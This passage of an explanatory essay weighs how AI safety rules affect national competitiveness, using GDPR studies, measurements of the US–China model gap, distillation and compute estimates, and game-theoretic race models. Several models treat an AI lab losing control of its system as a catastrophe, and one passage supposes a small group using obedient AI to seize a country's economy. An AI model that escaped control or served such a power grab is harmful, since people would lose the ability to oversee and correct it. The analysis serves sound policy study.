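The closest large example with measured effects is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that took effect in May 2018 and restricts how companies collect and use personal data. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the United States, the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent.

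The paper covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law. It also measured the gap between Europe and the United States, which can be larger than Europe's actual loss. An investor who backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin lowers the European figure and raises the American one. For a government worried about a rival, however, the gap may matter more than the loss.

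*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many apps have hardly any users, so losing a third of them matters less than it sounds. The fall in new apps may matter more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, and half as many attempts will produce fewer successes. Using a model of the market, the paper estimates that in the long run GDPR reduced both the use of apps and their value to users by about a third. Other changes to Google's store in those years could account for some of these declines.

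Both papers show that a law can reduce investment and new products by much more than companies' spending on compliance suggests. But they are a poor guide to the cost of SB 53, because the GDPR applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, while SB 53 applies to a few very large developers.

The GDPR is more like the AI law Colorado passed in 2024 than like safety rules for AI developers. As Alexander describes the Colorado law, when schools, hospitals or businesses used AI to make decisions about people, they had to assess the effects every year, notify everyone affected and let them appeal. He expected this law to do more damage than the developer rules, because some small organisations would give up on AI.

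### Why delay costs more when progress is fast

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a one-month delay sets a developer back about 1.2 points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median leading model since early 2024 has held first place for about seven weeks, so a one-month delay could take up more than half of that time.

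If progress speeds up, a month's delay means more lost progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The table applies several of METR's figures to the rate of 14 points a year.

| Assumed speed of progress | Points forgone in one month |
|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 1.2 |
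| 1.4 times as fast (METR's estimate with all developers included) | 1.6 |
| 1.9 times as fast (METR's main estimate for Anthropic) | 2.2 |
| 2.8 times as fast (top of the confidence interval) | 3.3 |

These figures are rough. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index, and the trend of 14 points a year already includes some of the faster months. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. The redactions keep outsiders from checking much of the evidence behind METR's wider conclusions.

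METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had not released the models responsible. The effect of a rule on progress therefore depends heavily on whether it delays only a model's release or also its internal use. If Anthropic has to wait a month before selling a model, its researchers can still use it to build the next one, so the company loses income but little progress. If the rule also forbids internal use until the tests are complete, the research slows. Even then, the loss would probably be less than the 2.2 points in the table, because the researchers could keep using the previous model.

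A point on the index may also mean less than it appears to. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI achieves much less in real work than benchmarks imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models, and people remained central to the research.

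O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. This would cut the cost of writing documents and reports, but it wouldn't shorten a thirty-day waiting period. As AI improves, governments could save developers more by shortening waiting periods than by simplifying forms.

### Whether rules can help developers

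Alexander thinks it is too early to say whether safety rules slow a country down. They might even help it by making its models harder for a rival country to steal and copy, since SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models. Krishnan replied that companies already protect models worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress did not seem to depend on stealing them. The reporting requirement also helps only if it leads a company to improve its security, and a company could comply by accurately describing weak protection.

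Clear rules might encourage companies to release products they would otherwise hold back for fear of lawsuits. Meta's decision in Europe shows that legal uncertainty can keep a product off the market, but the AI Act caused some of that uncertainty. A new law reduces uncertainty only once companies know how regulators and courts will apply it.

Rules might also increase demand. A hospital that can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one may buy neither, and a compulsory test would let a careful developer prove that its model is safe. The GDPR provides some evidence against a large effect. Janssen and colleagues estimated that total app use fell after the law took effect, whereas it should have risen if data protection had made people much keener to use apps. But trust may matter more to hospitals than to people choosing a free app.

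Alexander also argues that modest rules now could prevent harsh ones later. After a serious accident, governments might restrict AI as severely as they restricted aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thinks safety rules would probably be worth it if they halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe and added 1 per cent to training costs. Krishnan doubts that the current requirements would reduce the danger much, and nobody has measured whether they do.

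### Why cheap tests don't imply a cheap ban

Alexander's 1 per cent is what a developer pays to keep selling its product. A ban would forbid those sales, so even if the figure is right, we can infer little from it about what a country would lose by banning a use of AI.

Suppose a use of AI is worth $10 billion a year to a country and costs $100 million a year to test. If better models raise its value to $100 billion a year and the tests cost the same, the cost of testing falls from 1 per cent of the value to 0.1 per cent, but the cost of a ban rises from $10 billion a year to $100 billion. A government that can afford testing may therefore be unable to afford a ban.

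## How a difference in growth becomes a difference in power

A rule that lowers a country's growth rate reduces its output by a larger amount each year. Whether this changes the balance of power between countries depends on how fast their economies are growing. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other, because of a ban, grows by 2.5 per cent. After 30 years the first is about 16 per cent larger. If it spends 3 per cent of its output on its armed forces, the smaller country can match that amount by spending about 3.5 per cent of its own.

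If output instead doubles every 8 weeks in one country and every 10 weeks in the other, the first economy doubles 6.5 times in a year and the second 5.2 times, so the first ends up 2^1.3, or about 2.5, times as large. After three years it is 15 times as large, and 7 per cent of its output equals the other's entire output. In both examples the slower country grows at about four-fifths of its rival's rate. The gap becomes much larger in the second because the faster economy doubles almost twenty times in three years, whereas 30 years of 3 per cent growth is little more than one doubling.

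### Growth that speeds up

In these examples each country's growth rate stays the same. Under superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time, and a country that starts ahead pulls further ahead even if its rules are no better than anyone else's. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson explains how AI might cause this. A country can already invest its output in more machines, but not in more workers. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, a country could invest in more workers too, and they would produce more output to invest in still more workers.

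Davidson illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k is the strength of the feedback from output to growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.01 and time in years, a country that starts at 2 initially grows by 2 per cent a year, and a country that starts at 1 grows by 1 per cent.

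| Year | Country starting at 2 | Country starting at 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The larger country's output would become infinite in year 50, so the equation must stop being accurate before then, as land, energy or materials run short. It can only describe a period of acceleration.

The same equation can show the effect of a ban. If two countries both start at 2 and one adopts a ban that lowers its k by a tenth, to 0.009, the country without the ban is 7 per cent larger after 20 years, 40 per cent larger after 40, and almost six times as large after 49. A government that judged its ban by the first two decades would underestimate how far the country would later fall behind.

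All this depends on growth becoming very fast. World output has recently doubled about every 30 years. Davidson calculates that it would have to double every couple of years before one country could produce nearly all of it. He thinks output could plausibly double in a matter of weeks at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, the 16 per cent in the first example is a better guide than the figures in the table.

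### Could one country outgrow the world?

Davidson uses this model to ask whether the country that leads in AI could end up with more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

Trade is the first complication, because countries that trade with each other grow partly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every other country traded freely with the rest but not with the United States, they would form an economy three times its size and outgrow it. So a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give the United States that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70 per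 cent. China might reach half instead if advanced AI requires a huge amount of industrial construction. The United States and its allies together are already above half. But Britain's history also suggests that such a lead can be lost, because the United States and Germany later industrialised too and overtook Britain.

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an American economy cut off from it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the total. If its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months, and if output doubled every week, in 11 days. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate better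 terms. But Davidson assumes that every country loses the same share of its output, and a country that relies on AI for most of its work might lose more from a shortage of chips than its suppliers would lose from a shortage of AI.

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously. This is the spread of a technology from its developers to others through trade, copying, publication or theft. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century because they could adopt technology that already existed. In AI, even an announcement can help a rival. When OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a chart showing that more computing power improved the results, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy from an AI company, and take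 apart any robot or chip they obtain.

To prevent this, a government would have to bar its own companies from many profitable sales. Davidson expects companies to push hard for these sales, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, an American AI system might direct workers in a German factory as they build robots. Those robots would build the next generation of robots in Germany, where the government could tax the output and other companies could study the design.

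In a very fast economy, the benefit of diffusion would depend on who does the copying. If the follower has AI nearly as good as the leader's, copying may speed up as much as invention does, but if people have to do it, they may still need months. Suppose they need seven months and the leader's economy doubles every eight weeks. By the time they finish, the leader's economy will be about 14 times as large, and the product they copied will probably be obsolete.

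A group of countries might also hesitate for fear of setting a precedent. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson finds this only slightly reassuring, because a bloc with a common ideology might trust its members not to split again, AI might let them make binding promises, and a single country's government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

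He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it has more than half of world output, accepts lower output for a time, is well coordinated and works hard to keep its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their existing limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group could also seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to control its economy. If a country did get far ahead, it could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, where all but about a billionth of the sun's energy goes.

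Shulman's argument requires much less than 99 per cent of world output, since a rival two or three times as large may be frightening enough. The spread of technology also helps a country with a ban less than one that is merely behind. A country that is behind can copy the technology, but a country that has banned superorganisms already knows how to make them, or could find out, and its own law stops it from doing so. It can import what they produce, but it can't use them as a workforce.

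### How far ahead the leaders are

Nobody has yet observed growth of this kind, but researchers measure how long AI companies stay ahead of their rivals. They usually ask how long ago the leader's best model was as good as the follower's best model is today.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, uses a similar method. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated AI models like students sitting an exam. It assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

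1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

and then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out about eight months behind the leading American models.

DeepSeek's model was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek itself chose. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of the nine were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to pass them. In July 2026 CAISI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier. In hacking it matched one released only four months earlier, so a country can be closer behind in some dangerous abilities than it is overall.

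Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. The gap between open-weight models and closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers, is therefore a related measure of diffusion. Epoch AI estimated this gap at four months for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The gap was six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score. Open-weight models scored 8 points lower on average, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured for the leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months in October.

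These gaps may be underestimates, because open-weight models do worse on tests their developers can't see. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. American companies also hold back some of their best models for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the measured American lead for this reason, though the two-month figure is its author's own estimate.

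The choice of index matters at least as much. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that it was about five months behind the leading American models on Epoch's index, but only one and a half months behind on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. More than half of the second index consisted of short coding problems and tasks for agents, which were among Kimi K3's strengths. By late November, the same index showed a wide gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American companies had released stronger models by then, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests.

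Percentages can make a lead look even smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent in October. On Epoch's index, where the best score was then 169, 3 per cent would be about 5 points, or more than four months of progress.

Looking back can also understate how long a follower needs to catch up. From the trends in July, scaling01 forecast that the fastest-improving Chinese companies would match Claude Mythos Preview almost nine months after Anthropic announced it in April. The forecast is based on only a few data points, but it is closer to what a government wants to know about a new and dangerous ability.

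American companies have stayed ahead for more than three years, but companies elsewhere have usually matched each advance in well under a year. Such a lead gives a country somewhat better AI than its rival at any given time, but not the long monopoly that Davidson's scenario would need at current growth rates.

### How much of the gap copying closes

China would probably be further behind if its companies couldn't learn from American ones. ChinaTalk reports an estimate of this effect by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) as the leading Chinese ones. Going by how AI's abilities have improved with compute in the past, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that gap by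 distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

Besides distilling a rival's models, a company that is a few months behind can buy training material more cheaply, copy techniques that have already worked, and hire people who know about them. But Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new method immediately would have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the rival kept improving its own. It doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

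The gap may widen as companies get better at preventing distillation. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's early evidence suggests its new defences cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though the company expects people to find ways around them. The defences hide a model's reasoning, but customers who use the model for programming can still see and train on the code it writes. Tom's Hardware mentions an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States also restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

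### Models, compute and industry

A country with an excellent model can still have few computers to run it on. Suppose two countries have the same model, but the second has nine times as many chips. The second country can run nine times as many agents in its companies, laboratories and armed forces, even though a comparison of the models would show no gap. For this reason, Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that American policymakers should worry less about whether Chinese models catch up and more about keeping America's advantage in compute.

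Estimates of that advantage vary. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 per cent of total compute capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of more than six to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. The figure of 16 is higher partly because it compares leading AI companies rather than whole countries. All three imply a difference that copying a model can't remove, because a model can be downloaded in hours but chips have to be manufactured.

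Industrial capacity could favour China, which generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this helps China run less efficient chips but can't replace the advanced ones it lacks, and that industry already uses almost two-thirds of the electricity. This is convincing as long as chips are the scarcest input. If growth came to depend on robots that build more robots, factories and materials would matter more, and a country with the best AI models could still fall behind its rival in output.

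A rule can therefore slow one of these without slowing the others. For example, requiring tests of new models might shorten a country's lead in models by a few weeks, but it would not close any chip factories or power stations.

### How large a delay would have to be

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. In a passage that Qian quotes, he also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

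The present lead is the wrong number to start from, according to tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They want to know what the gap would be if the United States slowed down, because its rivals would then have less to copy. As a rough sketch, the lead left after a delay is

L − d(1 − s),

where L is the lead in months, d is the delay to the leader's progress, and s is the share of that delay that also slows the follower. With a lead of seven months and a delay of three, a follower that learns nothing from the leader cuts the lead to four months. If half of the delay carries over, the lead is five and a half months. Nobody has measured s, and it would probably fall as the follower got closer and had less left to copy.

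A rule's effect on a country's lead also depends on the kind of rule. A rule that delays only a model's release also makes foreign companies wait to copy it, and ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it. A limit on compute would do more to shrink the lead. If having 16 times as much compute puts a country 13 months ahead, each halving of its compute sets it back a little over three months. Giving up 2 per cent of compute for safety rules would set it back only a few days, or 1 to 3 per cent of a seven-month lead.

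Recurring delays are more dangerous than one-off delays. If a rule delayed each of the leader's new models by a month without slowing the follower, a seven-month lead would be gone after seven models. A ban that slowed the leader's progress by 10 per cent would erase the same lead in about six years.

Even a country that loses its lead may not lose much power. At present growth rates, a seven-month lead is worth little more than 1 per cent of output. If economies doubled every two years, it would be worth 22 per cent. For a rule to shift much power, the delay it causes has to be large compared with the lead, and the new leader has to stay ahead long enough to turn better models into more output or weapons. A delay of a few days could do this only if the countries were almost level and growth were already far faster than it is now.

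## Why a government may drop its rules when a rival has none

A safety rule may reduce a country's chance of leading in AI, while other countries share the protection. A government that weighs only its own gains and losses may drop such a rule. If its rival reasons the same way, both can end up worse off than before.

### A game between two countries

Suppose countries A and B both have safety rules and are equally likely to lead in AI. If one drops its rules, its chance of leading rises by q and its rival's falls by the same amount. Leading rather than following is worth V to either country. Dropping the rules also adds d to the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each country L whoever caused it. A country that cares only about itself will drop its rules if

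qV > dL.

Suppose V = 100, q = 0.3, L = 1,000 and d = 0.02. A country that drops its rules then gains 30 and loses 20. The table shows the result for A, then for B, relative to both keeping their rules.

| | B keeps its rules | B drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its rules | 0, 0 | −50, +10 |
| A drops its rules | +10, −50 | −40, −40 |

If country B keeps its rules, country A gains 10 by dropping its own. If B drops its rules, A loses 50 by keeping its own but only 40 by dropping them. A is therefore better off dropping its rules either way, and so is B. Once both have dropped them, they are again equally likely to lead, so their gains cancel, but the chance of a catastrophe has risen by 4 percentage points and each country loses 40. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by dropping its rules, yet both would prefer that neither had.

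If d is 0.04 instead, a country that drops its rules still gains 30 but loses 40, so neither country does it. The threshold is 0.03, where the gain equals the loss. A disagreement of a percentage point or two about d can determine whether there is a race, and nobody can measure the danger that precisely.

Governments have to act on what they believe about d. If d is actually 0.04 but both governments believe it is 0.02, both drop their rules and each loses 80. If only B makes this mistake, A keeps its rules and loses 70, including 40 from the danger B creates by dropping its own.

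V depends on what a government thinks its rival would do with the lead. If B is a trusted ally, A may put V at 20 and gain only 6 by dropping its rules. If A expects B to impose its political system on others, A may put V at 150. The gain is then 45, so A drops its rules even when d is 0.04. Shulman treated the spread of a stronger country's values as something that might happen to a government that kept its ban. In this game, a government that fears this outcome has a reason to give up its ban beforehand, whether or not the fear is justified.

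The kind of rule mainly affects q. A ban on a very productive form of AI might lower a country's chance of leading by 0.3. A testing requirement that delays developers by a few days might lower it by only 0.01, so dropping the requirement would gain only 1. The requirement would be worth keeping if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The dilemma can arise even without a shared danger. Suppose two governments ban superorganisms on grounds of cruelty, and the cruelty would harm only the country that allows it, by 20. If dropping the ban brings a gain of 30, both countries still drop their bans, but the gains cancel and each ends up 20 worse off.

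### When each country's choice depends on the other's

In this game, A's best choice is the same whatever B does, because each country that drops its rules adds its own share of danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead assumes that the full danger arises as soon as either country hurries. It models two states, one of which is certain to develop AGI.

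They find a prisoner's dilemma under the same condition, qV > dL, but not when the danger is greater. If d is 0.04, A has no reason to drop its rules first, since it would gain 30 and lose 40. But once B has dropped its rules, the whole danger already exists, and A can win back 30 without adding to it. So if both keep their rules, neither has a reason to change, and the same is true if both drop them. A government that takes the danger very seriously may still drop its rules because it doesn't trust its rival to keep its own.

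Abraham and colleagues also let the states choose again in each round until one develops AGI. Keeping the rules can then benefit a state before AGI arrives, perhaps because customers prefer reliable products. With d back at 0.02, a state that drops its rules alone gets 10 more if AGI arrives than it would have by keeping them. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, keeping the rules must earn the state 10 more per round to make up for this. If the chance is one in ten, about 1.1 more is enough, so it is easier for states to keep their rules while AGI seems far away.

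Another blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, replies to the writer Hunter Ash. Ash argued that a state could not safely hold back from building AGI unless it put the chance of disaster "well north of 50%", because a rival might build it in secret and win. The post assumes that nothing happens if both states hold back. If one builds superintelligence alone, it either wins something worth W or, with probability p, loses control and suffers a disaster that costs D. It prefers to hold back, provided its rival does too, if

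p > W / (W + D).

If the disaster is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent.

How much a state fears defeat has no effect on this threshold, whereas in the two-country game, fear of B's values pushed A to drop its rules. The results differ because in the two-country game somebody leads even if both countries keep their rules. That game describes testing duties fairly well, because the race continues under them. But if both countries keep a ban, neither gets the technology and neither is defeated by it. Fear of the rival then matters because each country needs to know that the other isn't cheating.

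*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes the problem as one of trust. It argues that if superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. States that put survival first should then prefer to cooperate.

Real rivals are rarely level. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states, one of which may be ahead. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, while one that pauses has none. The value of a safe win is set at 1. For two evenly matched states with everything at stake, their formulas give the following results:

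- If losing control would cost less than about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

The result changes if one state is well ahead. Suppose it would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice. When the harm from losing control is set between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the follower races, because the leader has little to gain from extra speed and the follower can hardly win without it. A strict country that is well ahead might therefore keep its rules while a country that is behind gives up its own. One state still wins when both pause, so what Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

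*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports behaviour that fits this pattern. Its game also shows that a prisoner's dilemma can hold across a wide range of disaster risks. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68 each if they avoided disaster. Mutual safety was therefore better once the risk of disaster passed about 13 per cent. But an unsafe player could expect 121.6 points against a safe one, again without a disaster. For players who were always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety was stable only above a risk of about 51 per cent.

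### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Its players are development teams, and the mathematics is the same whether they belong to companies or states. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

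If nobody knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ / (en),

or zero if μ is at least en. Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With μ at 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity removes the danger entirely, while having five such teams raises it to 80 per cent. Enmity has the same effect as a high V in the two-country game.

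This model assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success, which makes it predict more danger. In the two-country game, the same assumption would lower L from 1,000 to 100. A government would then weigh a gain of 30 against a loss of 2, and would almost always drop its rules.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. For the two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own capabilities or those of both teams. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety.

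Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two profit-seeking companies can change speed at any time, and the danger depends on how far the more capable one is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both race. When it is moderate, they may either race or show restraint, and when it is high, only restraint is stable. Hiding progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. This model is probably a better guide to governments than Armstrong's, because governments can respond to each other, while Armstrong's teams choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

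Regulation can also do harm in a race, according to Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. Their players may be companies or countries, and they tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe players develop AI s times as fast as safe ones but may lose everything in a setback, with probability p. When the prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, the result depends on p:

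- If p is below 1 − 1/s, the players do better by all being unsafe, because the extra speed outweighs the setbacks. A safety rule would make them worse off.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), they would do better by all being safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. A rule helps.
- If p is higher still, safe play spreads without a rule.

When players can go 50 per cent faster by being unsafe, a rule helps if the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. In that range, unsafe play is worth copying even though it leaves the group worse off, because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

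Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the players in the race, so a risk below 33 per cent does not by itself mean that governments should leave AI alone. A company might accept a 20 per cent chance of losing everything in return for more speed, but people outside the race could bear much of the damage and receive little of the prize. The measure is more reasonable if the players are countries whose citizens would suffer the setback, though it still leaves out other countries.

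These models assume a government either keeps its rules or drops them, but it can also weaken them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule can be worse than none. The players in its model are a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Both companies answer to the same regulator, and there is no rival country.

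A simple case of their equations shows how a safety rule can make a product less safe. Suppose the companies share the revenue equally, each gets 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.5, so the product has a safety level of 1 and both earn 0.75. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.9. The model maker can add nothing and leave the specialist to add the full 0.9. Safety then falls to 0.9, the model maker earns 0.9, and the specialist earns 0.09.

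If the regulator instead requires 0.6 from the model maker and 1.2 in the finished product, safety rises to 1.2 and both companies earn 0.84. Each gains because the rule guarantees that the other will do its part. This result depends on customers paying more for safer products. If they do, a government that exempts its leading model makers to help them against foreign rivals, but keeps a weak rule for everyone who uses their models, could end up with less safety than if it had no rules.

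### How companies pass on the pressure

A government can't easily work out how much a rule lowers its chance of leading. It relies partly on companies for the estimate, and they have an interest in making it high. In the two-country game with d at 0.02, a government that estimated q at 0.1 would keep its rules, but it would drop them if a company persuaded it that q was 0.3.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game in several steps between a government and a company. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, the company either complies with the rule or evades it. If the company evades it, the government can enforce the rule more strictly or tolerate the evasion. The company can also leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China rather than comply with its censorship laws. When several governments are competing for investment, a company can play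 them off against each other.

A company's threat to leave gives a government another reason to drop a rule. Suppose A would lose 15 in jobs and taxes if a company moved away. With d at 0.04, dropping the rules originally gained A 30 and lost it 40. Keeping the company raises the gain to 45, so A drops the rules, and the company may never have to move.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* collects several warnings that AI investment and companies may go abroad. OpenAI told the British government that AI investment and talent would go to places whose rules encourage development. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43 per cent of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Such statements are weak evidence of what companies will do, because they are easy to make and moving a company is expensive.

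How seriously a government should take a company's threat to leave depends on what the rule covers. If the rule applies to every product sold in the country, a company that moves its offices abroad must still comply or give up its customers there. But if it covers only models trained in the country, the company can train them elsewhere and keep selling them there.

Companies can also win over regulators directly. Lancieri and colleagues believe that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent it from enforcing the GDPR. A government influenced this way might weaken its rules even without a foreign rival, and then cite competition as the reason.

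Even a government that wants to resist companies faces a trade-off, which *AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) describes as a choice between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. If each country prevents arbitrage by strictly enforcing its own rules, companies may have to build separate products for each market, which raises their costs. Groups of countries with similar interests may agree on common rules to avoid both problems.

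### The case for staying ahead

People who want fewer rules may still think AI could do harm. Many argue that powerful AI is coming anyway and that it matters who gets it first. In 2023 Dario Amodei told the US Senate that AI could gravely threaten national security within two to three years, but that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. He has since called for AI companies to slow down.

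The strongest case for dropping the rules depends on a small lead becoming permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might stay behind forever. He considered a treaty very unstable, because either side could break away and reach superintelligence before the other reacted. Ash adds that nuclear deterrence offers little guidance. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but a country that has refrained from building AGI can't suddenly build it once its rival has won.

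Supporters of this view think that rules do more harm than compliance costs show. The Cato Institute (2025), an American think tank that favours free markets, also counts the products and inventions that regulation prevents.

ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) argues that the rules of America's allies also weaken American companies and help Chinese ones. It cites a RAND study which found that the Chinese share of the world market for language models rose from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The largest gains were in developing countries. This shows that customers can switch quickly, but a cheap new model could have attracted them whatever rules its competitors faced.

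A country might even drop its rules for the sake of safety. Suppose a catastrophe is 5 percentage points less likely if A leads than if B does, because A would be more careful with the most powerful systems. Dropping its rules raises A's chance of leading by 0.3, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1.5 points and offsets most of the 2 points that dropping them adds. The expected loss falls from 20 to 5. If d is 0.04, it falls from 40 to 25, which is less than the gain of 30, so a government that would otherwise have kept its rules drops them.

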